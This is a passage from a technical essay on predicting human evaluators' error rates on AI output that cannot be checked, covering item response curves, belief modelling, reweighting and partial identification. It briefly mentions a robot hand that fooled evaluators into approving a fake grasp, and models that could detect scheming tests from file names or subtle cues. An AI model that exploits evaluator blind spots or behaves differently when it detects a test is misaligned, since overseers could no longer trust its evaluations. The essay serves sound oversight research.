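P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *k* determines how sharply the error rate rises with difficulty. An evaluator whose skill equals the difficulty of the case is wrong half the time. With *k* = 1, an evaluator whose skill is two units above the difficulty is wrong 12% of the time, and one whose skill is two units below is wrong 88% of the time.

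Someone who guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, so some versions of the model cap the error rate at 50%. The cap is reasonable for exam questions that are merely hard, but it is dangerous when modeling evaluators of AI output, because it rules out cases that mislead most people.

This kind of model fits the experts in *EduPanel* well, since they missed larger planted errors less often. The odds that they missed an error were 2.4 to 1 for two-point errors, 1.4 to 1 for three-point errors and 0.8 to 1 for four-point errors. Each additional point reduced the odds by a little over 40%, as the formula predicts if difficulty falls steadily with the size of the error. However, three figures are too few to test the formula, and other curves that fit them would predict different odds for one-point errors.

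Two features of the model make it hard to predict errors in uncheckable cases. First, it places all cases on one scale of difficulty, so a case that is harder for one evaluator is harder for everyone. But an algebraist and a statistician would probably disagree about which of two proofs is harder to check. Second, it estimates a case's difficulty from how many evaluators got it wrong. For an uncheckable case, researchers have to predict the difficulty from something they can observe without knowing the answer, such as the length of a proof or its distance from the reader's speciality. The size of an error worked well in *EduPanel*, but researchers can't use it here because nobody knows it until they have found the error.

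Another option is to ask the evaluators how hard a case was. Zhang and Martinez had their AI judges rate difficulty from 1 to 5, but the ratings were only weakly related to actual errors. For four of the six models they could compare, the ratings explained less than 15% of the extra variation in error between items.

Human confidence has a similar weakness, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident about hard questions, and less overconfident or even underconfident about easy ones. Psychologists have long argued over how much of this effect is a statistical artefact, but if the effect is real, evaluators' confidence becomes more misleading as cases get harder.

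Suppose evaluators are 70% confident about every question and have a 70% chance of being right, so their confidence is perfectly accurate. Ten of them answer each question, and by luck some questions get only five right answers while others get nine. A researcher labels the first group "hard" and the second "easy", then uses the same answers to compare confidence with accuracy. The evaluators seem overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the evaluators' answers to label the questions and the other half to compare confidence with accuracy.

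The ends of the confidence scale can create the same pattern. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%. People who are always right can err only by reporting too little confidence, and people who are guessing can err only by reporting too much, so any random variation in their reports looks like a hard-easy effect. In some reanalyses that correct for both problems, little of the effect remains.

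Even so, there is good reason to expect evaluators to be overconfident on some hard cases, whether or not they are overconfident in general. An evaluator who cannot tell hard cases from easy ones will be about equally confident on both, and therefore too confident on the hard ones. This seems especially likely when the difficulty lies in a hidden flaw, because an unnoticed flaw does not make a proof feel any harder to read.

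### Modelling what the evaluator believed

An item response model can predict how often evaluators err without identifying the cause. In an early experiment on training AI with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched it on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling such beliefs. If developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the feedback as approval of grasping and train the hand to grasp the ball.

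In Lang and Forré's theory, each piece of AI behaviour *x* has a list of features. Let *λ*(*x*) be the features it really has, *ε*(*x*) the features the evaluator believes it has, and *R* the value the evaluator places on each feature. The evaluator's score for *x* is the sum of the believed features weighted by their values, *ε*(*x*)·*R*. With correct beliefs the score would have been *λ*(*x*)·*R*. The error is the difference,

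(*ε*(*x*) − *λ*(*x*))·*R*.

One of their examples is about computer code. With invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks that a valid program is worth 2 points and that a security vulnerability subtracts 5. If they miss the vulnerability in a valid program, they give the program 2 points when it deserves −3. If they miss every vulnerability, their scores contain no information about how they value vulnerabilities. A system that inferred their values from the scores might even conclude that they like vulnerabilities.

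A second program can solve this problem if it is also valid and the evaluator notices its vulnerability and scores it −3. Developers can compare the two scores, work out that a vulnerability lowers a score by 5 points, and correct the first score. The evaluator's mistake about the first program did no harm because the developers knew both what the evaluator had believed and that the program contained a vulnerability. In a case that humans cannot check, nobody would know whether there was a vulnerability.

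Developers cannot realistically expect a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement called "belief model covering". One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and evaluator scores that the other can, even if it uses quite different features. They prove that developers can recover the evaluator's true values from a covering model, provided that the scores leave no ambiguity about the values within that model.

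Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a highly capable AI system. The system's internal activity would stand in for the true features, and its activity when prompted to think like a typical human evaluator would stand in for the believed ones. They have not tested this, and they call the second part speculative because an AI system can imitate a person's verdicts without its internal activity resembling the person's beliefs. The system would also have to recognise features that people cannot. Their example was the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought only a vastly superhuman system could determine. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that Lean has since accepted a proof by a mathematician working with an AI model, so this requirement seems less remote than it did in 2025. But Lean could check that proof, and people would have no similar way to confirm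 what the system recognised in an uncheckable case.

### Telling errors from preferences

AI developers also ask people which of two answers is more helpful, or which plan is better. Suppose an evaluator regularly picks a flattering answer over a blunt and more accurate one. The same verdicts could come from someone who enjoys flattery and is willing to give up some accuracy for it, or from someone who wants accuracy but is distracted by flattery, in which case the verdicts are errors.

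The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an idealised version in which we have a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. He thinks nobody knows how to get from this table to a reasonable account of what the person wants.

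Christiano argues that a perfect model of someone's behaviour only allows an AI system to copy that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The error model provides this information, so he calls it "the main affair". He doubts that describing human imperfections is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. The usual way of training AI models does not help, because it rewards accurate predictions of behaviour, whether that behaviour reflects mistakes or preferences.

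*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this problem. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that produces *π* whatever the reward function is.

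A natural response is that such a planner is absurd and that we should look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours absurd explanations. Here are three of them:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

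Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases. Reversing both what the person wants and how they plan gives another explanation of about the same length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in.

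Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which observation cannot provide. They give the example of a contestant in a spelling competition who says a wrong letter, swears and blushes. We take the embarrassment as a sign that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly, but this relies on an assumption about what embarrassment means. Researchers who use careful judgement as a reference answer for questions of value also make a normative assumption, namely that people's considered preferences are their real ones.

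For factual judgements, a reference answer solves most of this problem. If a Lean proof refutes a claim, then regardless of their preferences, an evaluator who judged the claim true was wrong.

### How far extra assumptions help

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the person, and modest assumptions are enough to avoid it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The first was that people plan almost optimally. The second was that researchers know what people want in half of the tasks. Researchers can then learn people's biases from those tasks and use them to infer what people want in the rest. This is the same strategy as learning evaluators' errors on cases that humans can check and using them to predict errors on cases that humans cannot.

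The experiments used simulated people in small grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Rohin Shah described the results in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Without either assumption, the inferred goals were worthless, as one would expect from the theorem. With either assumption, the method did slightly better than methods that treated people as perfectly rational or as rational with some random noise. This advantage appeared only when every method used the same neural network to represent planning, and the network's inaccuracy hurt performance far more than the method improved it. Shah was surprised that knowing half of the goals helped only a little more than assuming near-optimal planning.

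The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he could not define "the same" formally, because a single planner could contain a rule to behave differently in one situation. He relied instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. Anyone who applies an error model to cases that humans cannot check faces the same difficulty, since evaluators could have a bias that appears only in those cases.

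Most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses a simpler error model called noisy rationality, in which people can choose any option but are more likely to choose better ones. Shah explained to Filan that, under this model, systematic mistakes tend to look like preferences. If 70% of evaluators choose the worse of two answers because they miss its flaw, the model implies that they prefer it.

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what that person wants. To prove this, Hong and colleagues constructed a hypothetical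 person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

The optimistic result is a limit on the damage. Let *θ*\* be the numbers that describe what the person really wants, and *θ̃* the numbers that the researchers infer. Let *π*\* be the person's real behaviour and *π̃* the behaviour that the model predicts for someone who wants *θ*\*. Then, under certain conditions,

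E[‖*θ̃* − *θ*\*‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) · E[*D*(*π*\*, *π̃*)].

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred wants. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* depends on how strongly behaviour responds to wants. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit on the error in the inferred wants.

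The main condition is that behaviour responds to wants in an orderly way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but in their experiments the predicted pattern held for several simulated biases. They also tested the pattern with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and inferred the pad's position from the program's flights. As the researchers' model of the players became more accurate, so did the inferred position, with no sudden failures.

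This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data are sufficient to identify what the person wants. Their limit is also hard to use where it would be most valuable, because researchers can calculate it only if they already know what the person wants. They have to compare the person's behaviour with what the model predicts for someone with the same wants. In Lunar Lander, they knew what the person wanted because they had chosen where to put the landing pad.

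## Extending the error model beyond the measured cases

Researchers build error models on checkable cases and want to use them on uncheckable ones. How safely they can do that depends on where the new cases lie relative to the measured ones.

Suppose researchers have sorted checkable cases into five levels of difficulty and measured evaluators' error rate at each level. If evaluators err on 9% of cases at level 3 and 13% at level 4, the error rate halfway between is probably about 11%. This interpolation assumes only that error rates don't jump between neighbouring levels. If a level is rare among the measured cases but common among the new ones, researchers can reweight the measured cases to match. If they have no measured cases at that level, reweighting can't help, and any prediction has to come from assumptions.

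### Reweighting rare cases

Reweighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the error rate for each type of case stays the same. In an invented example, there are 2,000 checkable cases, with 495 at each of levels 1 to 4 and only 20 at level 5. Evaluators err on 4%, 6%, 9% and 13% of cases at the first four levels and on 4 of the 20 cases at level 5, for an overall error rate of about 8%.

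In a new batch, 60% of cases are at level 5 and 10% are at each of the other levels. Researchers give each measured case a weight equal to its level's share of the new batch divided by its level's share of the sample. A case at level 5 gets a weight of 60%/1% = 60, and every other case gets about 0.4. The weighted error rate is 15%, a much better prediction for the new batch than 8%.

The price is precision, because the prediction now depends mostly on 20 cases. If evaluators had made one mistake fewer on those 20, it would have been 12%. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

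(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 55 here. The 2,000 cases are worth roughly as much as 55 cases drawn from the new batch.

If some of the new cases are at level 6, the weight for that level is its share of the new batch divided by zero. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) discusses this problem for researchers who use data from an old way of making decisions to evaluate a new one. Where the old data contain no similar decisions, the weights are infinite. Researchers can use a fitted model's predictions instead, but only on the strong, unverifiable assumption that the model extrapolates accurately. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that this assumption places no constraint on the answers for cases unlike any in the training data.

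The overlap between measured and new cases also depends on which features researchers record. If they record only length, they can probably find checkable cases of the same length as the uncheckable ones. But two arguments of the same length can differ greatly in how easily they mislead a reader, so length alone is unlikely to determine the error rate. Adding subject, style, authorship and abstractness makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but a measured case is then less likely to match a new one on every feature.

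In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) encountered this problem with AI judges that stated how likely an answer was to be correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities on one of eight tasks, such as school mathematics or coding, and applied it to another. Reweighting the first task's questions to resemble the second's left the average squared error unchanged at 0.362. In the typical pair of tasks, a simple program could tell the two sets of questions apart perfectly from their wording, so there was no overlap for reweighting to use. In an artificial test with plenty of overlap, the same procedure reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256.

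The effective sample size did not show how much the old questions differed from the new ones. It was typically 23.9 out of a possible 24, which normally indicates that two sets of cases are very similar. Here it was high because the old questions were all so unlike the new ones that they received nearly equal weights after the usual cap on extreme weights. Anyone who reweights human error rates should therefore check for overlap directly.

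A standard correction fitted on the old task made the judges' probabilities worse in 34% of transfers to a new task. That share fell to 12% when Afrin and Shihab fitted the correction to just 16 labelled answers from the new task. Researchers can't obtain even that many labels for cases that humans cannot check.

### Three curves through the same five points

Now suppose that researchers have measured 400 cases at each of levels 1 to 5 and want to predict the error rate at level 10, where they can check nothing. They fit an item response curve with a ceiling *C*, the highest error rate that evaluators can reach:

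*e*(*b*) = *C* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*b* − *m*))),

where *b* is the difficulty level, *k* is the steepness, and *m* is the level at which the error rate reaches half its ceiling. The table shows the best fits for ceilings of 100%, 50% and 30%.

| Level | Measured error (standard error) | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% (1.0) | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 6% (1.2) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
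| 3 | 9% (1.4) | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 13% (1.7) | 13.2% | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 19% (2.0) | 18.9% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| 8 | none | 46% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | none | 67% | 44% | 29% |

The standard errors are √(*e*(1 − *e*)/400). Every curve comes within about 1 percentage point, or half a standard error, of every measured rate, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. But the curves' predictions for level 10 range from 29% to 67%.

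On yes-or-no questions, the 50% ceiling is the cap that guessing puts on error rates in exam models. Only the first curve allows for cases that mislead people so consistently that reversing their verdicts would make them more accurate. With a ceiling of 30%, evaluators are right at least 70% of the time however hard the case is, but this does not necessarily require skill. If evaluators accept every answer they cannot follow, and 30% of those answers are wrong, their error rate will level off at 30%. The ceiling then reflects the AI system's accuracy and would change with the system.

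If evaluators err independently, an eleven-member panel's majority verdict would be wrong about 7% of the time under the lowest curve, 34% under the middle one and 88% under the highest. Researchers who chose the wrong curve might therefore convene a panel whose verdicts are worse than a single evaluator's.

The standard error of the prediction, the usual measure of uncertainty, is misleading here because it covers only sampling error and assumes that the curve is right. At level 10, it is about 8 points for the 100% ceiling, 2.5 points for the 50% ceiling and less than 1 point for the 30% ceiling. The lowest curve seems the most precise because it has almost reached its ceiling by level 10, and the researchers chose that ceiling themselves.

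More cases at levels 1 to 5 would separate the curves very slowly, because well below its ceiling, any curve of this type grows by a roughly constant factor, here about 1.5 per level, and the ceiling barely affects its shape. Researchers would need about 50,000 cases per level, roughly 130 times as many as they have, for an 80% chance of telling the 100% ceiling from the 50% ceiling at the 5% significance level. Separating the 100% ceiling from the 30% ceiling would take about 6,000 per level.

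Checking cases at one harder level would separate the curves far better than checking tens of thousands of extra easy cases. The two higher curves differ by 0.3 points at level 5 and by 10 points at level 8, and the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If researchers could also check cases at level 8, they would need about 450 cases at each of the six levels to reject the 50% ceiling when the 100% curve is true, and about 1,500 per level to reject the 100% ceiling when the 50% curve is true. The second number is larger because a slightly flatter version of the 100% curve also passes close to 36% at level 8.

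### Why more data may never settle it

Even these calculations assume that the true curve has this general shape. Another curve could match the measured rates exactly at levels 1 to 5 and jump to 90% at level 6. Unlimited data from the first five levels couldn't rule it out.

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision comes from a limited sample and disappears as the sample grows. An identification problem remains no matter how large the sample is, because the data are of the wrong kind. Predicting the error rate at level 10 from cases at levels 1 to 5 is an identification problem. Manski calls solving such problems with untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation".

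A short proof by Afrin and Shihab applies here. It compares two possible worlds that are identical in everything researchers can observe. Evaluators have a 25% chance of being wrong about a particular uncheckable case in one world and a 75% chance in the other. Any prediction method has the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answer, which must be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

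Machine learning researchers have studied a more general version of this problem under the name of domain adaptation. A program learns from labelled examples in one domain and must make predictions in another, where it sees examples without labels. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

- Covariate shift holds.
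- The examples in the two domains look similar.
- Some rule of the kind the program can learn is accurate in both domains.

Covariate shift has been proved insufficient when combined with only one of the other two conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) formally states that any learning method will then face some problems on which, at least half the time, it does no better than a coin toss.

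One of the survey's examples shows how this can happen. In our terms, it places checkable cases at odd positions along a line and uncheckable cases at even positions. Evaluators are right about every checkable case and wrong about every uncheckable one. The two sets alternate so finely that they look alike, and covariate shift holds because no position appears in both. But no simple rule is accurate for both sets, and a program that learns from the checkable cases that evaluators are always right will be wrong about every uncheckable case.

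Researchers can examine whether the uncheckable cases resemble the measured ones, though much harder cases probably won't. But without reference answers for the uncheckable cases, they can't test whether a single rule predicts human errors accurately in both groups.

Reweighting can even make predictions worse. In another example, adapted from the same survey, difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and evaluators are right about every measured case except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers' model can switch only once, from predicting "right" to predicting "wrong". Its best fit puts the switch at 0.7, so it wrongly predicts errors between 0.9 and 1. If all the new cases lie in that range and evaluators are right about them too, reweighting fixes the problem, because the model then fits only the hardest measured cases, which evaluators got right. But if another AI system produced the new cases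 and evaluators are wrong about all of them, reweighting turns a model that predicts every verdict correctly into one that predicts every verdict incorrectly. The researchers have the same data in both situations, so they cannot tell whether covariate shift holds, as in the first, or fails, as in the second.

These worst-case results show that no method is guaranteed to work, but not that extrapolation usually fails. Few people would expect real errors to alternate between odd and even positions, but anyone who dismisses such possibilities is relying on a belief about how evaluators make mistakes and should state it as an assumption.

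### What each assumption buys

Manski recommends starting with no assumptions, seeing what the data imply, and then adding assumptions one at a time. The result is usually a range instead of a single number, which is why economists call the approach partial identification. Suppose that 80% of a batch is checkable, with an error rate of 10%. The remaining 20% is uncheckable, so its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The error rate for the whole batch therefore lies between

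0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

This range is 20 points wide, which equals the uncheckable share. If researchers assume that evaluators do as well on uncheckable cases as on checkable ones, the range shrinks to a single value, 10%. This assumption is a version of "missing at random", which Manski considers rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. It is particularly doubtful here, because cases are often uncheckable for the same reasons that make them hard to judge.

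Many assumptions fall between these extremes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how far the unobserved average can be from the observed one. If the error rate on uncheckable cases is between 0 and 30 percentage points higher than on checkable ones, the rate for the whole batch is between 10% and 16%.

If none of the cases in a batch can be checked, there are no measurements to narrow the range of possible error rates, so any narrowing has to come from assumptions. The next table applies several assumptions to the error rate at level 10 in the three-curve example, ignoring sampling error.

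| Assumption | Error rate at level 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Error never falls as difficulty rises | 19% to 100% |
| Error never falls, and rises by at most 6 points per level | 19% to 49% |
| Error rises by between 2 and 6 points per level | 29% to 49% |
| Logistic curve with a 50% ceiling | 44% |

The assumption that error never falls as difficulty rises is called monotonicity. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), Manski and Pepper began the study of assumptions like this in 2000. Monotonicity gives only a lower limit on error in cases harder than those measured, so it can show that evaluators are too unreliable but never that they are reliable enough. It can also fail, for example if evaluators become suspicious of impenetrable proofs and reject them, because they will then be right about more of the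 flawed proofs at the hardest levels than at intermediate ones.

An upper limit requires a limit on the slope. Khan and colleagues assume that the outcome changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance from the measured cases, so the range widens steadily with distance. If *L* is 6 percentage points per level, the upper limit is 25% at level 6 and 49% at level 10. They suggest trying several values of *L* to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Raising *L* to 10 points per level raises the upper limit at level 10 to 69%.

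The measured data can suggest a value for *L*. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that a function's slope outside the measured range stays between its smallest and largest slopes within that range. In our example, the error rate rose by 2, 3, 4 and 6 points between successive levels, so under this assumption it should keep rising by 2 to 6 points per level. This gives the range of 29% to 49% in the table.

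But an ordinary S-shaped curve can break this rule, because it is steepest in the middle and the measured levels may cover only its lower end. The curve with the 100% ceiling rises by 7 points between levels 5 and 6 and by more than 10 between levels 7 and 8.

Pfister and Bühlmann's approach can also limit how fast the slope changes. The successive rises in our example grew by 1, 1 and 2 points. If each further rise is 1 to 2 points larger than the last, the error rate at level 10 will be between 64% and 79%. This range doesn't overlap with the previous one, even though both assume that the unmeasured levels are no more extreme than the measured ones. No error rate at level 10 satisfies both limits, a possibility that *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) notes for combinations of bounded-variation assumptions. With 400 cases per level, sampling error is also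 too large for the data to show how fast the slope changes.

The more researchers assume, the less believable their conclusions become, a general trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A single predicted error rate for uncheckable cases is the strongest kind of conclusion, so it requires the strongest assumptions. If researchers publish a table like the one above, readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

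### When a new kind of error appears

All these methods assume that difficulty is a single scale, with level 10 further along it than level 5, but it might not be. Bowkis and colleagues describe two kinds of error in AI-generated safety research that might be rare among the measured cases but common beyond them.

Some errors are "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI agent might write a test to find out whether another model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that a reviewer would never check. Such a mistake might be easy to correct once someone points it out, but an evaluator can miss it even in short,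 simple work that ranks low on any ordinary scale of difficulty.

People also make errors when they judge arguments they cannot follow at all. A second reading might help someone who understands an argument but overlooked a step, but it would not help someone who lacks the concepts. That person has to rely on something else, such as the argument's style or the author's reputation. We can learn little about how well these substitutes work from how often readers overlook steps in arguments they understand.

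Even an accurate prediction of familiar errors can fall far below the total error rate if a new kind of error appears. Suppose the lowest of the three curves correctly predicts that familiar errors affect 29% of verdicts at level 10. If a new kind of error makes half of the remaining verdicts wrong, the total error rate is 29% + 0.5 × 71%, or about 65%. The cases at levels 1 to 5 might contain no sign of the new kind of error.

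Researchers have found it hard to put even ordinary tasks on one scale of difficulty. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used a separate measure for each of five types of task. It measured the difficulty of additions by the number of carries, anagrams by the number of letters, and geography questions by how little known the city was. It then converted each measure to the percentage of people expected to fail, so that the measures could be compared. Nobody could verify such a percentage for a case that humans cannot check, because nobody knows who has failed.

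Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and use 18 scales for different kinds of knowledge and ability. They define the difficulty of a question as

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If *B* is 10, one person in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. Their calibration showed that the same number can mean different things on different tests: level 7 on a set of reasoning tests corresponded to about level 9 on an international school test. Because *p* is in the formula, this definition also fails when nobody can say which answers are correct.

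Romero and colleagues also have an AI model rate each question's demands using written descriptions of each level, and a similar method might work without a reference answer. Researchers could then compare the demands of an uncheckable case with those of measured cases, scale by scale. But a case can fall within the measured range on every scale and still be a new combination. For example, evaluators might have judged long arguments with familiar concepts and short arguments with unfamiliar ones, but never a long argument with unfamiliar concepts.

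Fitting a separate curve for each kind of error is a sensible precaution. In the invented example, evaluators made 52 errors at level 4 and 76 at level 5. Suppose that 1 of the 52 and 6 of the 76 were failures to understand a concept, and the rest were slips. These counts are too small to prove anything, but they suggest that a second process is starting near the top of the measured range, even though the total error rate looks smooth. Separate curves cannot reveal a kind of error that first appears at level 6.

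### When a mechanism justifies the curve

Extrapolation works best when a well-tested theory explains what produces the numbers. Pfister and Bühlmann mention that physicists can measure gravity in a laboratory and use the result to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket into space. They can do this because the laws of physics determine how the relationship continues beyond the measured range.

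The discovery of Neptune allows a direct comparison between extrapolating from a fitted curve and extrapolating from a mechanism. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that a simple numerical pattern, the Titius–Bode law, matched the distances of the known planets from the Sun. It also matched Uranus, discovered in 1781, to within about 2%. For the next planet it predicted a distance of 38.8 times the Earth's, but Neptune's is about 30 times. Nobody had a tested explanation of why the pattern should hold. Urbain Le Verrier instead used Newton's theory of gravity to work out what unseen planet could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of the position he had calculated. His estimate of its distance was too large, partly because he had started from the Titius–Bode value.

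Even Newton's theory had limits. Le Verrier also used it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, but that planet doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the oddity.

A mechanism that researchers merely assume is much less reliable. To estimate the risk from small amounts of bacteria in food or water, researchers usually measure infections at high doses and extrapolate to low ones. The standard models assume that each bacterium has its own independent chance *p*₀ of causing disease, so the simplest one gives the risk from a dose of *k* bacteria as

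1 − exp(−*p*₀*k*).

In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015) tested this approach on 2,073 caterpillars in two experiments. They fitted two standard models to the higher doses, chose the one that fitted better, and predicted mortality at the next lower dose. The prediction was 87% too high in one experiment and 161% in the other. The bacteria were not acting independently, because each one releases toxins that help the others to invade. The researchers showed this by varying the amounts of bacteria and toxin separately.

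Extrapolation can also make a risk look smaller than it is. *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice* (Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik, 1981) found that in one group of mice, a straight line from high doses of a carcinogen down to zero would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. Many people had considered the straight line cautious. In the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* on environmental health risks, most of the experts still recommended it as the default for whole populations, unless enough data justify another model.

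For human evaluators, the most promising candidates for a mechanism are simple limits on attention and memory. Suppose that a proof's flaw is visible only to a reader who has followed every step before it, and that readers lose track at any given step with probability 0.2%. The chance of missing a flaw after *n* steps is

1 − 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 4% after 20 steps, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. This is almost the same formula as the one for bacteria, and it could fail for a similar reason. Readers get tired, and a reader who has misunderstood an early definition is more likely to misread later steps, so lapses may not be independent.

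Researchers could test this mechanism as Cornforth and colleagues tested theirs, by varying the possible causes separately. They could change a proof's length without changing its concepts, give some readers breaks, or plant a misleading definition early. In mathematics, they could also use machine-checked proofs much longer than any panel could judge reliably, which would bring the long cases within the measured range. If the mechanism held up, they could reasonably use it to predict how often people lose track of a long argument about AI safety that nobody can check. It would not predict how often people accept an argument because they share its mistaken premise.

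## Testing the prediction on harder cases whose answers are known

Researchers can test an extrapolation before they rely on it by substituting the hardest checkable cases for the uncheckable ones. They fit an error model to the easier checkable cases, use it to predict evaluators' errors on the hardest checkable cases, and compare the predictions with the errors evaluators made.

In the three-curve example, researchers could fit each curve to levels 1 to 4 and use it to predict the error rate at level 5, where evaluators err on 19% of 400 cases.

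| Assumption | Prediction for level 5 | Prediction for level 10, once level 5 is included |
|---|---|---|
| Error stays at the last measured rate | 13% | 19% |
| Curve with a 30% ceiling | 16.9% | 29% |
| Curve with a 50% ceiling | 17.9% | 44% |
| Curve with a 100% ceiling | 18.7% | 67% |

The measured rate has a standard error of 2 points, so the result is evidence against the flat prediction but is consistent with all three curves, whose predictions for level 10 still differ widely. This test covered a gap of one level. Researchers who want to predict errors five levels beyond their data need a test with a gap of about five levels.

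The 400 cases are also only one test of the step from level 4 to level 5, because they share a subject and a pool of evaluators. Repeating the test in algebra, medicine and programming would probably reveal more than adding another thousand algebra cases.

### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off between "easy" and "hard" widens the gap between the levels used to fit the model and the levels it predicts, but leaves less data for fitting. If researchers fit the curve with the 100% ceiling to levels 1 and 2 only, it still predicts 19% at level 5, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 68%, compared with 13% to 26% when they use levels 1 to 4. Almost any result would fall inside the wider interval, so the test could hardly show that the model was wrong. It makes sense to try several cut-offs and see how quickly the predictions get worse as the gap grows.

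A higher cut-off creates a different problem, because reference answers tend to be least reliable for the hardest cases. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that AI classifiers tend to get wrong, and Guo estimates that about 36% of them have a wrong label. The estimate relies partly on a human annotator, who accepted 29% of the wrong labels on control images with known answers. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 44%, but the correction itself makes an assumption about human error on harder cases, namely that the annotator missed wrong labels as often on the hard images as on the controls. Machine-checked proofs are therefore most valuable for the hardest cases.

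Researchers also need to rank the cases by difficulty without using the errors they want to predict. For checkable cases, they could use a separate group's error rate, but for uncheckable ones they would need something like an expert's rating of difficulty, which may predict errors less well. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares the two kinds of measure on 339 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The share of students who got a question wrong explained 27% of the variation in AI models' average accuracy, while the points examiners assigned to the question explained 15%. A fair test should use the kind of difficulty score that will be available for uncheckable cases, even if a better one exists for checkable cases.

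The scores must also spread the cases out. Zhang and Martinez asked AI judges to rate difficulty on five levels, and one judge put all 250 items in the lowest two, which leaves nowhere to put a cut-off.

Finally, researchers should commit to their predictions before anyone counts the errors on the hard cases. Some of the many possible combinations of curve, cut-off and difficulty score will fit those cases by luck. If researchers adjust the model after seeing the result, they have used the cases for fitting and need new ones for the next test. They should also state whether they are predicting the error rate, the kinds of error, or which verdicts are wrong.

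### Cases that become checkable later

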